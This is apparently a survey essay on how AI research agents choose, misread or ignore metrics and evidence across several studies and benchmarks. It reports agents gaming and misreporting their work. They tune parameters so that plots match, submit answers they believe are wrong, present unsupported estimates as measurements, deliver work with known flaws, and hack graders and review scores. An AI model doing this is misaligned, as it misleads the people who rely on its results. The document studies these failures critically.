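Judging programs only by force calls, which are easy to count, would have been an example of the McNamara fallacy, because an agent could have reduced the count simply by stopping before the molecule had settled. Tsypin and colleagues rejected any program whose average energy reduction, as a ratio to Sella's, was below 1. They also required improvements to hold on a second set of 465 structures. The energy check rejected 115 of GPT-6 Astra's 672 candidates and 8 of Fable's 108. Without it, any of those that also used fewer force calls could have been counted as improvements.

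Khan and colleagues anticipated different shortcuts. Before every round, they checked that nobody had altered the evaluation file. They also gave each model ten seconds to process the whole benchmark, so that the agent couldn't score well by hiding a slow search inside the model. The loop didn't count improvements of less than 0.0005, which was about the variation between identical runs. Before each experiment, the agent had to state a result that would prove its idea wrong. Finally, they tested the winner once on fresh data, because picking the best of many attempts tends to favour lucky ones.

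These precautions came from people who knew what a bad solution would look like. Two of the wireless researchers had written the earlier theory of the problem, and they gave the agent that work to read. As at InnoCentive, people who knew the field decided what counted as success. Reading the earlier work may also have helped the agent, but no agent worked without it, so we can't tell from this campaign how much.

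After each evaluation, the chemistry agents also received a record for every molecule, with its force calls, final energy and whether it had settled. These records let an agent see which molecules a change had helped or harmed, not just whether it had helped on average. Fable once spent 160 minutes studying individual structures between two attempts, and then changed how the program prepares a molecule before the first force call. Similarly detailed feedback would have exposed the boreal losses in the fire model. But all three chemistry agents received these records, including the one running on Grok, which achieved little, and Tsypin and colleagues did not test any agent without them.

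The energy check still used an average. Fable's program passed it comfortably on pairs of amino acids and drug-like molecules, but 18.7% of the pairs ended at least 1 kilocalorie per mole higher in energy than with Sella, as did 38% of the molecules surrounded by water. More cases ended lower by the same margin (24.8% of the pairs and 51% of the molecules in water), so the average represented the overall result fairly. A chemist interested in one particular pair would still want to check it, and a stricter rule could limit how many molecules end up worse.

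*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes similar protections. The system measures scores outside the code its agents can edit. In one task, where agents try to train an image classifier quickly, it also rejects any attempt below a minimum accuracy, much as the energy check rejects programs that stop too soon.

Even a protected score can be wrong if the simulation behind it is wrong. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes agents that developed a player for the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. One method seemed to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points. It tried out moves in copies of the game, but the copies contained the same random numbers as the original, so the player could see future events. With new random numbers, the gain disappeared. Testing against real opponents revealed other mistakes, including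 a bug that made the player sell all its pieces in one turn far more often than it did in simulation. The live and simulated versions encoded one of the player's inputs differently, so knowing more about the game's strategy would not have revealed that bug.

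## Agents tested on problems from several sciences

An agent may fail at research because it can't carry out an analysis or because it misinterprets the results, for example by misunderstanding a metric. Some evaluations across the sciences score these abilities separately. In most of them, agents run instruments and programs well but are worse at interpreting the results. GPT-6 Astra did solve an advanced set of physics problems almost perfectly, but the problems specified exactly what to calculate.

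### Labelling how agents reason

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight domains. Four domains mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required forming and testing hypotheses: identifying metal ions in a solution, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and inferring how hidden resistors were connected. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. The agents combined three base models with two simple scaffolds. They handled the easier procedures reliably, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest ion and spectroscopy problems.

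To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in several hundred traces. Each step could be a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement about the evidence or a commitment to an answer. The model then linked related steps, for example evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted, or a hypothesis to its updated version. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns such as untested claims (hypotheses with no link to a test) and ignored evidence (evidence the agent never used).

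In one trace, an agent trying to identify a molecule simulated the spectrum of its best candidate. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that the candidate must be wrong but submitted it anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. It understood the evidence but didn't act on it, much like the models that described a flaw in their child-welfare predictions but left it in the code.

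### What the rates mean

The table shows how many traces contained each pattern at least once.

| Pattern | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | not reported | 23% | 24% | 8% |

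The 68% figure given earlier is the share of traces in which an agent ignored at least one piece of evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. A longer trace has more chances to include an ignored result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best, ignored evidence in more traces than GPT-OSS-120B, possibly because it tended to make the most tool calls. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in the procedural domains, where agents were most successful. The labelling instructions treated every tool output as evidence, which would include messages that are harmless to ignore, such as confirmation that a file had been saved.

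The 26% is also a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it. Unresolved contradictions are a more direct sign of bad reasoning, and they appeared in about a quarter of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. A passage in the paper's appendix gives much lower revision rates for these two models, 4% and 1%, and does not explain the difference. The overall 26% fits the rates in the table.

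Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time. Their review mostly tested the labels and links that the model produced, but untested claims and ignored evidence are identified by missing links. The model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and it read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed some real links. This would make the agents look more careless than they were.

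The models are also old (GPT-4o is from 2024 and the other two are from 2025), so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents make these mistakes.

### From ignored evidence to a misread metric

None of the trace labels recorded which metric an agent used or whether it was suitable. In the domain where agents trained predictive models, the task required a minimum R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains. Because the task assigned this metric, the study can't show whether agents prefer well-known ones. The labels also don't show whether ignorance caused the mistakes, though Ríos-García and colleagues separately analysed how knowledge and reasoning predict success.

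The findings do make it more plausible that agents fixate on metrics partly because they overlook evidence. An agent that overlooks results it already has could also miss signs that a metric has stopped measuring anything useful, such as the single-book groups at Amazon.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes more precisely where agents' reasoning fails. In a controlled experimental environment, agents could restore a system's behaviour without identifying what had gone wrong. They reliably interpreted isolated pieces of evidence and revised their hypotheses. They could also find the decisive observation in a full experimental record once they had been told what to expect from each possible cause, but they could not work out those predictions themselves.

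The same weakness could explain why an agent fails to question a metric. If better matching had raised the coherence of Amazon's book groups, the groups could have stayed large enough to browse. If coherence had risen because the groups were breaking up, many would contain only one book. An agent that doesn't work out these two predictions has little reason to check the groups' sizes, even if it would understand the result.

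### A variable with a misleading name

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) describes a clear example from neuroscience of agents misunderstanding a quantity. Zhang and Branson gave agents the data, code and text from eight papers on brain activity in mice, and asked them to convert each dataset into a common format for a decoder, a program that predicts a mouse's behaviour or situation from the activity of its neurons. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each converted every dataset three times.

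Every run produced a file that the decoder could use, but only 11 of the 48 runs passed all the automatic checks. Some failures were defensible departures from the reference solution. One expert rated 1,236 individual decisions in these runs and found fault with only 159 (13%), but one bad decision can ruin a dataset.

In one experiment, mice had to lick to the left or the right, and the agents had to record which side each mouse chose. The data included a variable called "R" that marked the trials on which right was the correct side, though it looks like a record of licks to the right. If a mouse should have licked right but licked left, R was true and the agent should have recorded "left". Four of the six runs copied R, although an agent could have discovered what it meant by comparing it with the times of the licks or with the record of the mouse's mistakes.

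In all four of those runs, the decoder's accuracy was 4% to 7% higher than with the reference solution, so it did not reveal the mistake. Accuracy measures how well brain activity predicts whatever label the decoder is given, even if that label is the wrong one.

On another dataset, Claude Code averaged brain activity over 750-millisecond periods, which removed much of the change over time researchers would want to study. The decoder then beat the reference solution on four of five variables. The agent had matched the periods to the timing of the images shown to the mice, so there is no sign that it was chasing a higher score.

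More background might have prevented some of these errors, but the agents already had the papers, the code, and instructions to check their assumptions against several sources. In all six runs on one dataset, the agents wrote notes that correctly distinguished an "experiment" (the recording from one layer of the brain) from a "session" (all the layers recorded together), but then treated each experiment as a separate session.

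Newer models and a revised prompt improved the agents' individual decisions. The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91% when other models graded its decisions against the reference solutions. But again, only 11 of the 48 runs with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 under that prompt passed every automatic check.

Models were also poor at finding these errors in finished work. Without the reference solutions, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes the human expert had found, and Codex caught 56%. With the solutions, they caught 72% and 86%, but raised many false alarms. These results are another reason to be cautious about the labels in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, although deciding whether a step is a hypothesis should be easier than deciding whether it is scientifically sound.

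### Scoring interpretation separately

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) scored agents on how well they used virtual laboratory instruments and analysed the measurements. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements, but only 28% to 46% of those for analysis. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the lost marks, and mistakes in quantitative analysis for about 36%. Analysis included extracting numbers and choosing formulas, so an agent could score low without misunderstanding a quantity. The best analysis score came from Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models.

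*SCIRIGOR* (2026) compares an agent's claims both with the agent's own results and with the correct ones. GPT-5.6, on a low effort setting, scored 97.9% for consistency between its claims and its own results, but only 47.2% for the accuracy of those results and 52.5% for the accuracy of its claims. A reviewer who checked only whether the text matched the tables would therefore miss most of the agent's errors.

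The scoring method can also change how large the problem looks. *DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents hold back when a metric is invalid, so it comes close to measuring metric fixation. A program that scored the agents' execution found that they responded correctly at 17% of the points where they should have held back. Experts who read the reports put the figure at 50%. Where the evidence was valid and the agents should have gone ahead, the program scored them as correct at 90% of the points and the experts at 75%. Agents were better at going ahead than at holding back under both methods, but the gap was 73 percentage points in the program's scores and 25 in the experts'.

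An agent may also appear to interpret data well when it is only recalling the answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions from a benchmark on single-cell biology. A reference statistic from the supplied data could settle only 22 of them, and for four of those the data did not support the official answer. The researchers used the other 18 to test whether agents changed their answers when the evidence was removed or reversed.

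### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Researchers can also prevent agents from recalling known answers by inventing the scientific laws they must discover. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) explain that each world has about five laws, which differ from those on Earth. An agent has up to 24 hours to discover them using three to six simulated instruments. One part of the agent proposes hypotheses, another decides which to test, and a third carries out the experiments.

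GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every law in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. These scores overstate the models' ability, because each is the best of three runs and submitting false laws doesn't lower it.

The invented worlds have no literature, so they have no headline metric for an agent to chase. But they show that agents can learn some of what matters in a new field by experiment, without background reading. The agents may have missed the other laws because they designed poor experiments, or because their knowledge of Earth's science misled them, as knowledge of biology seemed to mislead the models in Pareto's tasks. Running the same worlds with neutral names for everything in them would help separate these explanations.

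ARIA also set an engineering problem with an assigned metric. Agents mixed 40 ingredients to make a material, and their score combined the material's quality with a penalty for using more than 15 experiments. When agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Rowstron and Chadha attribute this to Gemini's tendency to write ambitious search programs that didn't suit the budget, though it could look like fixation on quality with too little regard for the number of experiments.

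In *Unsatz* (2026), agents modelled simulated systems without being told what form the equations should take. The two best agents, running on GPT and Claude, solved 86 of 160 problems between them, and the two worst, running on Gemini and Kimi, solved 34. In one problem, three agents wrote programs that accidentally ignored the experimental settings. The Claude agent tested a minimal example and fixed its program. The Kimi agent blamed the fitting software, the DeepSeek agent substituted a formula it had derived by hand, and both then submitted constants they described as validated. Both agents could have found the fault without knowing anything about the simulated system.

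### Physics problems with one right answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence against the idea that agents fail because they don't understand specialist fields. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts across theoretical physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues believe that no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them, though a world expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less.

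| Agent's base model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. Several of its answers first appeared wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance. Scores were similar without web search, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature.

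Some of the other agents' mistakes resemble those of the physics students who applied a law where it didn't apply. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but the paper with the closest calculation used five dimensions. With web search, Gemini and GLM used that paper's formulas without adapting them. On a problem about particles in a fluid, Claude Opus 5.5 similarly used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those given in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web search, so access to the paper may have caused it. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems.

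The problems had to have a single answer that a program could check, so people had already made the decisions that matter most in choosing a metric. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. To make the answer easy to grade, the final version added a formula for the material's response and specific values for the particles' mass and speed. The agent had to produce two numbers without deciding whether the rate was worth knowing, which material to study or what to ignore. An agent that does well on such problems might calculate AUROC correctly when asked and still report it when a hospital needs to know how many alarms will be false.

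Chandra and colleagues note that calculations like these come late in research, after physicists have chosen a question and turned it into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that people may find uninteresting, and agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They have not measured either tendency, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

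When it had web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, a less clearly defined one that showed a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either. But the official solution relied on a loose reading of the question, so these failures are weak evidence about the agents' scientific judgement.

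## Case reports and failure analyses

The errors with numbers that researchers have found by closely reading agents' runs fall into four groups. An agent may choose the wrong number, misread the right one, accept a number because it matches what it expected, or ignore a number that should have changed its conclusion. Chasing a headline metric would belong to the first group, but many of the best-documented cases belong to the other three.

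### From 100 tasks to 45 failure modes

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* presents AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs on 100 tasks built from published papers in seven fields. For each task, an agent reads what scientists knew before the paper appeared and what puzzle remained, but not how the paper solved it. Seventy tasks are open-ended and thirty have a numerical target. Eight combinations of base model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, attempted each task once.

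Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, without a checklist. They grouped the faults and revised the groups until they found no new kinds in further runs, which left 45 failure modes. According to an appendix, however, the failure modes came from an AI judge's notes. Three experts independently labelled 50 runs. After five rounds of revising the definitions, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge running on Claude Opus 5 then labelled all 800 runs. Its agreement with the experts on their 50 runs had a kappa of 0.75.

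Five of the failure modes directly concern metrics or scores.

| Failure mode | What the agent does | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Tests a model on data the agent made up, or relies on a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| Metric misalignment | Chooses a metric that doesn't reflect the aim of the research | 68.1% |
| Right for the wrong reason | Reaches a target through a bug, a leak or luck | 43.8% |
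| Grader-fitting and data leakage | Tunes its work to the test, or lets test data into training | not stated |
| Review score hacking | Exploits or leans too heavily on an automatic score | one borderline run |

These rates are probably too high. The judge was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, and a program sent back analyses that were too thin, so the judge would have found fault with good work too.

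Another problem with the rate for metric misalignment is that the agents could not see which measure the original paper had used. In the example the researchers give, Claude Sonnet 5 studied how the use of digital technology differs between small firms of different sizes. The judge faulted it because the target was root-mean-square error, the typical size of a model's prediction errors. The agent may have given a sensible answer to a different question, so some of the 68.1% could reflect how hard it is to guess another researcher's metric.

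### Wrong number chosen

In one AutoResearchEval case, Gemini 3.5 Flash was comparing several indicators of coronary artery disease. The target was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in different groups, so calculating it requires knowing when each patient fell ill. The agent simulated patients with and without the disease but included no dates of onset. It then ranked the indicators by AUROC, although their scores differed by only 0.004, which was within the noise.

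The agent itself chose AUROC, a famous metric that could not be used to answer the question. But it evidently knew the usual supplements to AUROC, because it also reported calibration, precision-recall results and an analysis of whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm. It mistakenly treated a question about time as an ordinary prediction problem, and a briefing on the weaknesses of AUROC might not have corrected that.

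A particle-physics study gave agents a more open choice. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked whether the arrival times of light at a single detector in ice could distinguish muons from electrons, their lighter relatives. Agents could simulate both particles passing the detector at distances of 10 to 25 metres. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 runs and two Gemini 2.5 models did eight, under four sets of instructions.

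A good measure for this problem is the share of an event's photons that arrive almost immediately after the first one:

early share = photons arriving within a short time window of the first ÷ all photons in the event.

The best window is about one nanosecond. None of the five Claude agents given only the research question found this measure, but they did not all favor one famous number either. Two led with skewness (how lopsided the arrival times were), and one each led with the number of hits, the median arrival time and the number of photons.

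Another five Claude agents had to follow a checklist that included challenging their own conclusions. All five calculated some version of the early share, but four used windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which hid most of the difference between the particles. Those four got AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.66, so they discarded the early share, although it was the right measure and the low AUROCs came from the long windows. Three of them counted photons instead, which separates the particles but doesn't answer a question about arrival times.

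Agents' bias toward the familiar is clearer in their choice of tools. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a group of agents attempt four machine-learning projects from idea to paper. In a project using the card game Hanabi, the coding agent kept installing a well-known Hanabi program that nobody maintains any more. Trehan and Chopra told it to use an alternative, but when an unrelated error appeared, the agent attributed the error to the alternative and went back to the old program. In another project, it loaded a dataset's standard columns and initially missed a separate column containing each prompt's context.

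Trehan and Chopra attribute these habits to the training data, which fits the idea that models favour whatever they have read about most. They noticed the pattern while running their own system and made no controlled comparison. The pattern also concerns software and data formats rather than metrics, which the same agents might choose more carefully. Zhang and Branson saw something similar in neuroscience, where agents sometimes applied a common convention to a dataset that it did not fit.

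Agents may also do badly when nobody assigns them a metric. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested agents on seven stages of an analysis of fly behaviour and examined successive versions of the agents' code by hand. The agents struggled most when they had no criterion for success and had to judge their own results. None solved the stage that tracks flies through a video, where they had to invent their own test. But tracking several flies that pass in front of one another is also a hard visual problem, so the missing metric may not have been the main obstacle.

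### Right number misread

Eulig found that in seven of the 28 physics runs, the agent's result held up but its explanation was wrong. In three of the seven, Claude received only the research question. The agents in these three runs considered early light, but they defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. This measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. When Eulig used a fixed window on the same events, the order reversed.

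| Average share of photons, 10 metres from the detector | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Within one nanosecond of the first photon | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The agents had actually detected a difference in brightness. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. An event with more photons is more likely to include a few that arrive very late. If nearly all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts about 2.5 nanoseconds. A single photon arriving at 100 nanoseconds stretches that quarter to 25 nanoseconds, so almost every photon counts as early.

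The three agents noticed that the difference faded at greater distances and limited their claims accordingly. They correctly identified where the measure worked, but their explanation of why it worked was wrong. This error would cause problems for somebody who relied on the explanation to design a different detector, though it might never affect somebody who used the measure only at 10 metres.

The other four runs used the spread of arrival times. The agent in one of these runs had received background information containing a false statement about early light. It tested the statement and correctly rejected it, as did the other four Claude agents with the same instructions. It then claimed, without checking against its data, that muons have a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds because of the geometry of their tracks. Its own table showed 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than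 the 6.5 for electrons.

When the instructions supplied the formula for the early share and the physics behind it, the five Claude agents no longer had to decide what to measure. All five used the formula properly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per event.

Eulig classified the runs alone, after they had finished, by comparing each final report with the agent's data. He released the simulations, so others can recalculate the figures. But in a sample this small, the boundary between categories still matters. The conference abstract of *Position* counts four wrong explanations among the eight Gemini runs, while the paper counts three. The paper classifies one further run as an ordinary failure because the agent claimed almost complete separation where its data gave an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance.

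In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave an agent system called CMBAgent data on exploding stars and asked it to estimate the share of the universe that is dark energy and the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. These data can't determine the Hubble constant without separate information about how bright the stars really are. Rawat and Flek found that the agent's estimate of the constant only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed at the start. The agent still reported the estimate as a measurement in all four runs that finished.

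The middle of that range is 70, close to published values, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt the answer. The automatic score, which compared the agent's results with the literature, did not reveal the problem either. For this task it covered only dark energy, where the agent was almost exactly right, and it came to 0.97 out of 1. Rawat and Flek found the problem in a separate assessment of whether the results were physically plausible and whether the agent had disclosed their weaknesses.

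The paper describes fitting the Hubble constant as an unauthorised addition, but its own prompt included an explicit instruction to fit it. The agent should still have warned the user that the data could not support the resulting value, as an astronomer probably would have.

Agents can also report a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes these errors from invented figures and notes that no study has measured how often each occurs. The distinction matters because comparing a report with a list of every number the code produced would expose an invented figure but could miss a misplaced one.

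### Number accepted because it matched expectation

The main example of "right for the wrong reason" in AutoResearchEval comes from a run with MiniMax M3. The agent was trying to sort noisy signals into classes and had a published paper's results to compare with. It made its own data. Each simulated signal rose and fell according to the formula

V(t) = A × (e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁)),

where A sets the height and the two τ values set how quickly the signal rises and fades. Each class had its own range of values for A and τ. The agent then added noise.

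One step of the agent's method fitted a curve to each noisy signal and passed the clean curve to the classifier. The agent used the same formula for the curve as it had used to create the signals, so fitting approximately recovered the values of A and τ that defined each class, which made the signals easy to classify. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8% at this step, and final accuracy was around 90%. The published paper reported the same 28.8-percentage-point gain and a similar final accuracy. The agent took this agreement as confirmation that its method worked.

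The AI judge called this a leak, because the agent's simulation had put the answer back into the input. Fitting a curve to remove noise is legitimate if real signals have that shape. The agent had assumed they did, so its experiment could not test this. The exact match should also have raised suspicion, because a simulation with invented settings would not normally reproduce someone else's result to a tenth of a percentage point.

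This agent may have understood accuracy as a metric, but it had no reason to question a result that agreed with the paper. Knowing the published number made the problem worse, because the agent used it to check data that could not be checked that way.

In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted the parameters of a chemical model to the known temperatures at which four related compounds break down. The model reproduced those temperatures to within about 0.1 degrees, and the agent presented the agreement as evidence for a mechanism. This was circular, because the agent had chosen the parameters to produce that agreement. An automatic grader gave its conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the original paper. The AI judge found the circularity by reading the code.

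Agents also accept results that look too good to be true, such as the 100% accuracy that The AI Scientist v2 reported on an invented task. According to an online summary of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents described an average error of zero as validation of a hypothesis.

Agents sometimes produce the expected result deliberately. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation and got a rigorous paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. During the work, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. Schwartz, a physics professor, could recognise what had happened, but a user who knew less would have seen only that the plots agreed.

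### Number ignored

Trehan and Chopra describe an agent that paid too little attention to a well-known number. The project tested a new way to train Dreamer, a program that learns to act by building a model of its surroundings. To show an improvement, the agent needed a working copy of the original as a baseline. It rewrote the program in different software and accidentally fed it rewards of zero, so part of the program had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below established results, but the agent went ahead with the comparison.

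Any difference between the new method and a broken baseline would have been meaningless. The agent needed to check its baseline against the field's published figures, as a newcomer obsessed with those figures would have done. Failing to check is nearly the opposite of metric fixation, although it could still come from a lack of domain background.

Trehan and Chopra had assigned another agent in the same system to evaluate finished experiments, and it did identify the problem, reporting that the broken set-up had hidden any signal. The two agents used different base models, so this doesn't prove that the coding agent could have identified it too. But it suggests that a check before the experiment, with instructions to stop if the baseline was too weak, could have prevented the waste.

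In AutoResearchEval, one agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network's R² was only 0.076, and the agent noted that such networks usually exceed 0.6. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the abstract opened with the 22.4% figure. The agent had already identified the fault, so more background would not have helped.

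A simulation of zinc in cells contains a similar mistake. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated in its report that healthy cells have 10 to 100 picomolar of free zinc, but the healthy cells in its simulation had 0.46 picomolar. It reported that zinc rose 640-fold and 1,300-fold in cancer cells, but these increases came largely from the unrealistically low starting point. The judge estimated that a realistic starting point would have given increases of about 6-fold to 60-fold. The agent had found the right background figure and did not compare it with its own result.

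Agents sometimes overlook a number that should warn them about their analysis. When Rawat and Flek asked CMBAgent to estimate a galaxy's dark matter, one run put a parameter at about 30, the highest value it had allowed. That usually means the limit rather than the data determined the answer. Two other runs gave implausibly low values for the same parameter. None of the runs flagged the problem. The mass estimates also differed almost 800-fold across the five runs, but the runs were independent, so no agent could have seen that disagreement.

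External review can repair some of these errors. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran agents' draft papers and reproduced the reported numbers in every one. The worst fault was in how one agent interpreted its results. It had tested whether adding a numerical representation of some data improved a model, and had planned to use scrambled versions as controls. The scrambled versions changed the results as much as the real one did. The agent had written a rule for this situation in advance, but it presented the improvement in the abstract without applying the rule. After the review, it changed its main conclusion to say that it had not established an improvement.

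*DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test based on simulated medical records, also found that some agents ran an analysis and then neither cited the result nor revised their answer. Some correct answers were not based on the analysis that was supposed to support them, which a grader who looked only at the answers would have missed.

The most frequent failure mode in AutoResearchEval was that the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the work without correcting it. The AI judge decided that this happened in 82.5% of runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* concludes that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking their work, acting on what they find and asking whether the method was sound. The researchers did not test that explanation, and they have less confidence in labels for this type of failure because experts found them harder to agree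 on.

### Which failures get published

Researchers choose cases that make a point, so an agent that chose a suitable metric and interpreted it correctly would seldom get a case report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* discusses at greatest length four runs that its researchers found counterintuitive, and its appendix gives an example chosen to fit each failure mode. Eulig chose a physics problem in which plausible measures were known to fail. Rawat and Flek deliberately asked for quantities that the data could not determine. Trehan and Chopra reported all four of their projects, including the one that ended in an accepted paper, but four projects by one team can't establish a failure rate.

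The opposite bias also exists, because people look harder at results that seem wrong and so are likely to miss errors that produce a believable number. The estimate of the Hubble constant and the matching accuracy figures were discovered because somebody examined the method behind a good-looking result. Agents' papers that nobody has checked may contain similar errors.

The judges are a further source of error. *Beyond fabrication* says that the evidence against agents' reports comes almost entirely from expert review or from a single language model, and that no known study has had people check the verdicts by judging each claim before seeing the verdict on it. AutoResearchEval avoids one form of selection by labelling every run, successful or not, but its judge had to look for dozens of faults in each. To estimate how often agents misunderstand a metric, researchers would need to give randomly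 chosen runs to specialists who had no quota to meet and did not know how the runs had scored.

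## Whole research projects judged by experts

An expert who reads an agent's finished paper can judge whether the result was worth having, which automatic scores usually don't measure. In the few projects that experts have judged this way, agents mostly did badly. But an agent can get a low grade because it misunderstood the field, stopped too early, claimed work it never did or ran out of ideas. Only misunderstanding is a clear reason to give it more domain background.

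### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

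The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which they call Personas, asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing the numerical weights inside it. The other, TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, though some differences are harmless. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when accuracy had fallen, without seeing the correct answers for the new data.

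An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model credit, rented processors and web access. It used the OpenClaw scaffold, which works with models from different companies. The agent could get reviews from a helper agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
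|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about error loops expected an agent to get stuck in one, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software bug.

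The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said in a side comment that the AI's paper missed the point of his team's paper. The agent was given a deliberately open question, so it could have missed that point and still answered well. But both reviewers also identified specific faults unrelated to their preferred approach.

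### What the reviewers objected to

The Personas agent chose to measure traits such as cheerfulness and formality mainly by the share of a model's words that appeared on a list of words typical of the trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the score could have risen simply because the model had picked up the vocabulary. Africa called this "a weak and potentially circular measure".

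The word count was a badly chosen metric, but not a famous one. Africa also complained that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and suggested an established scheme such as OCEAN, the "big five" of personality psychology. The agent would have done better to follow convention here.

The TabPFN agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "proof by example". His own experience was also that those signals don't work, so the agent's mistake was to generalise from them.

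The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions. Its AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes the agent had made to the data, but only 0.60 on real changes. The paper included both figures, and Nguyen praised how honestly it presented its limitations.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though they identified five other failure modes. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed to support them. An agent mainly pursuing an impressive number would have had a reason to keep them.

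| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is worth publishing | Both agents presented negative results from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets as substantial findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviews criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| Too little backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones, though it had about 110 hours left |
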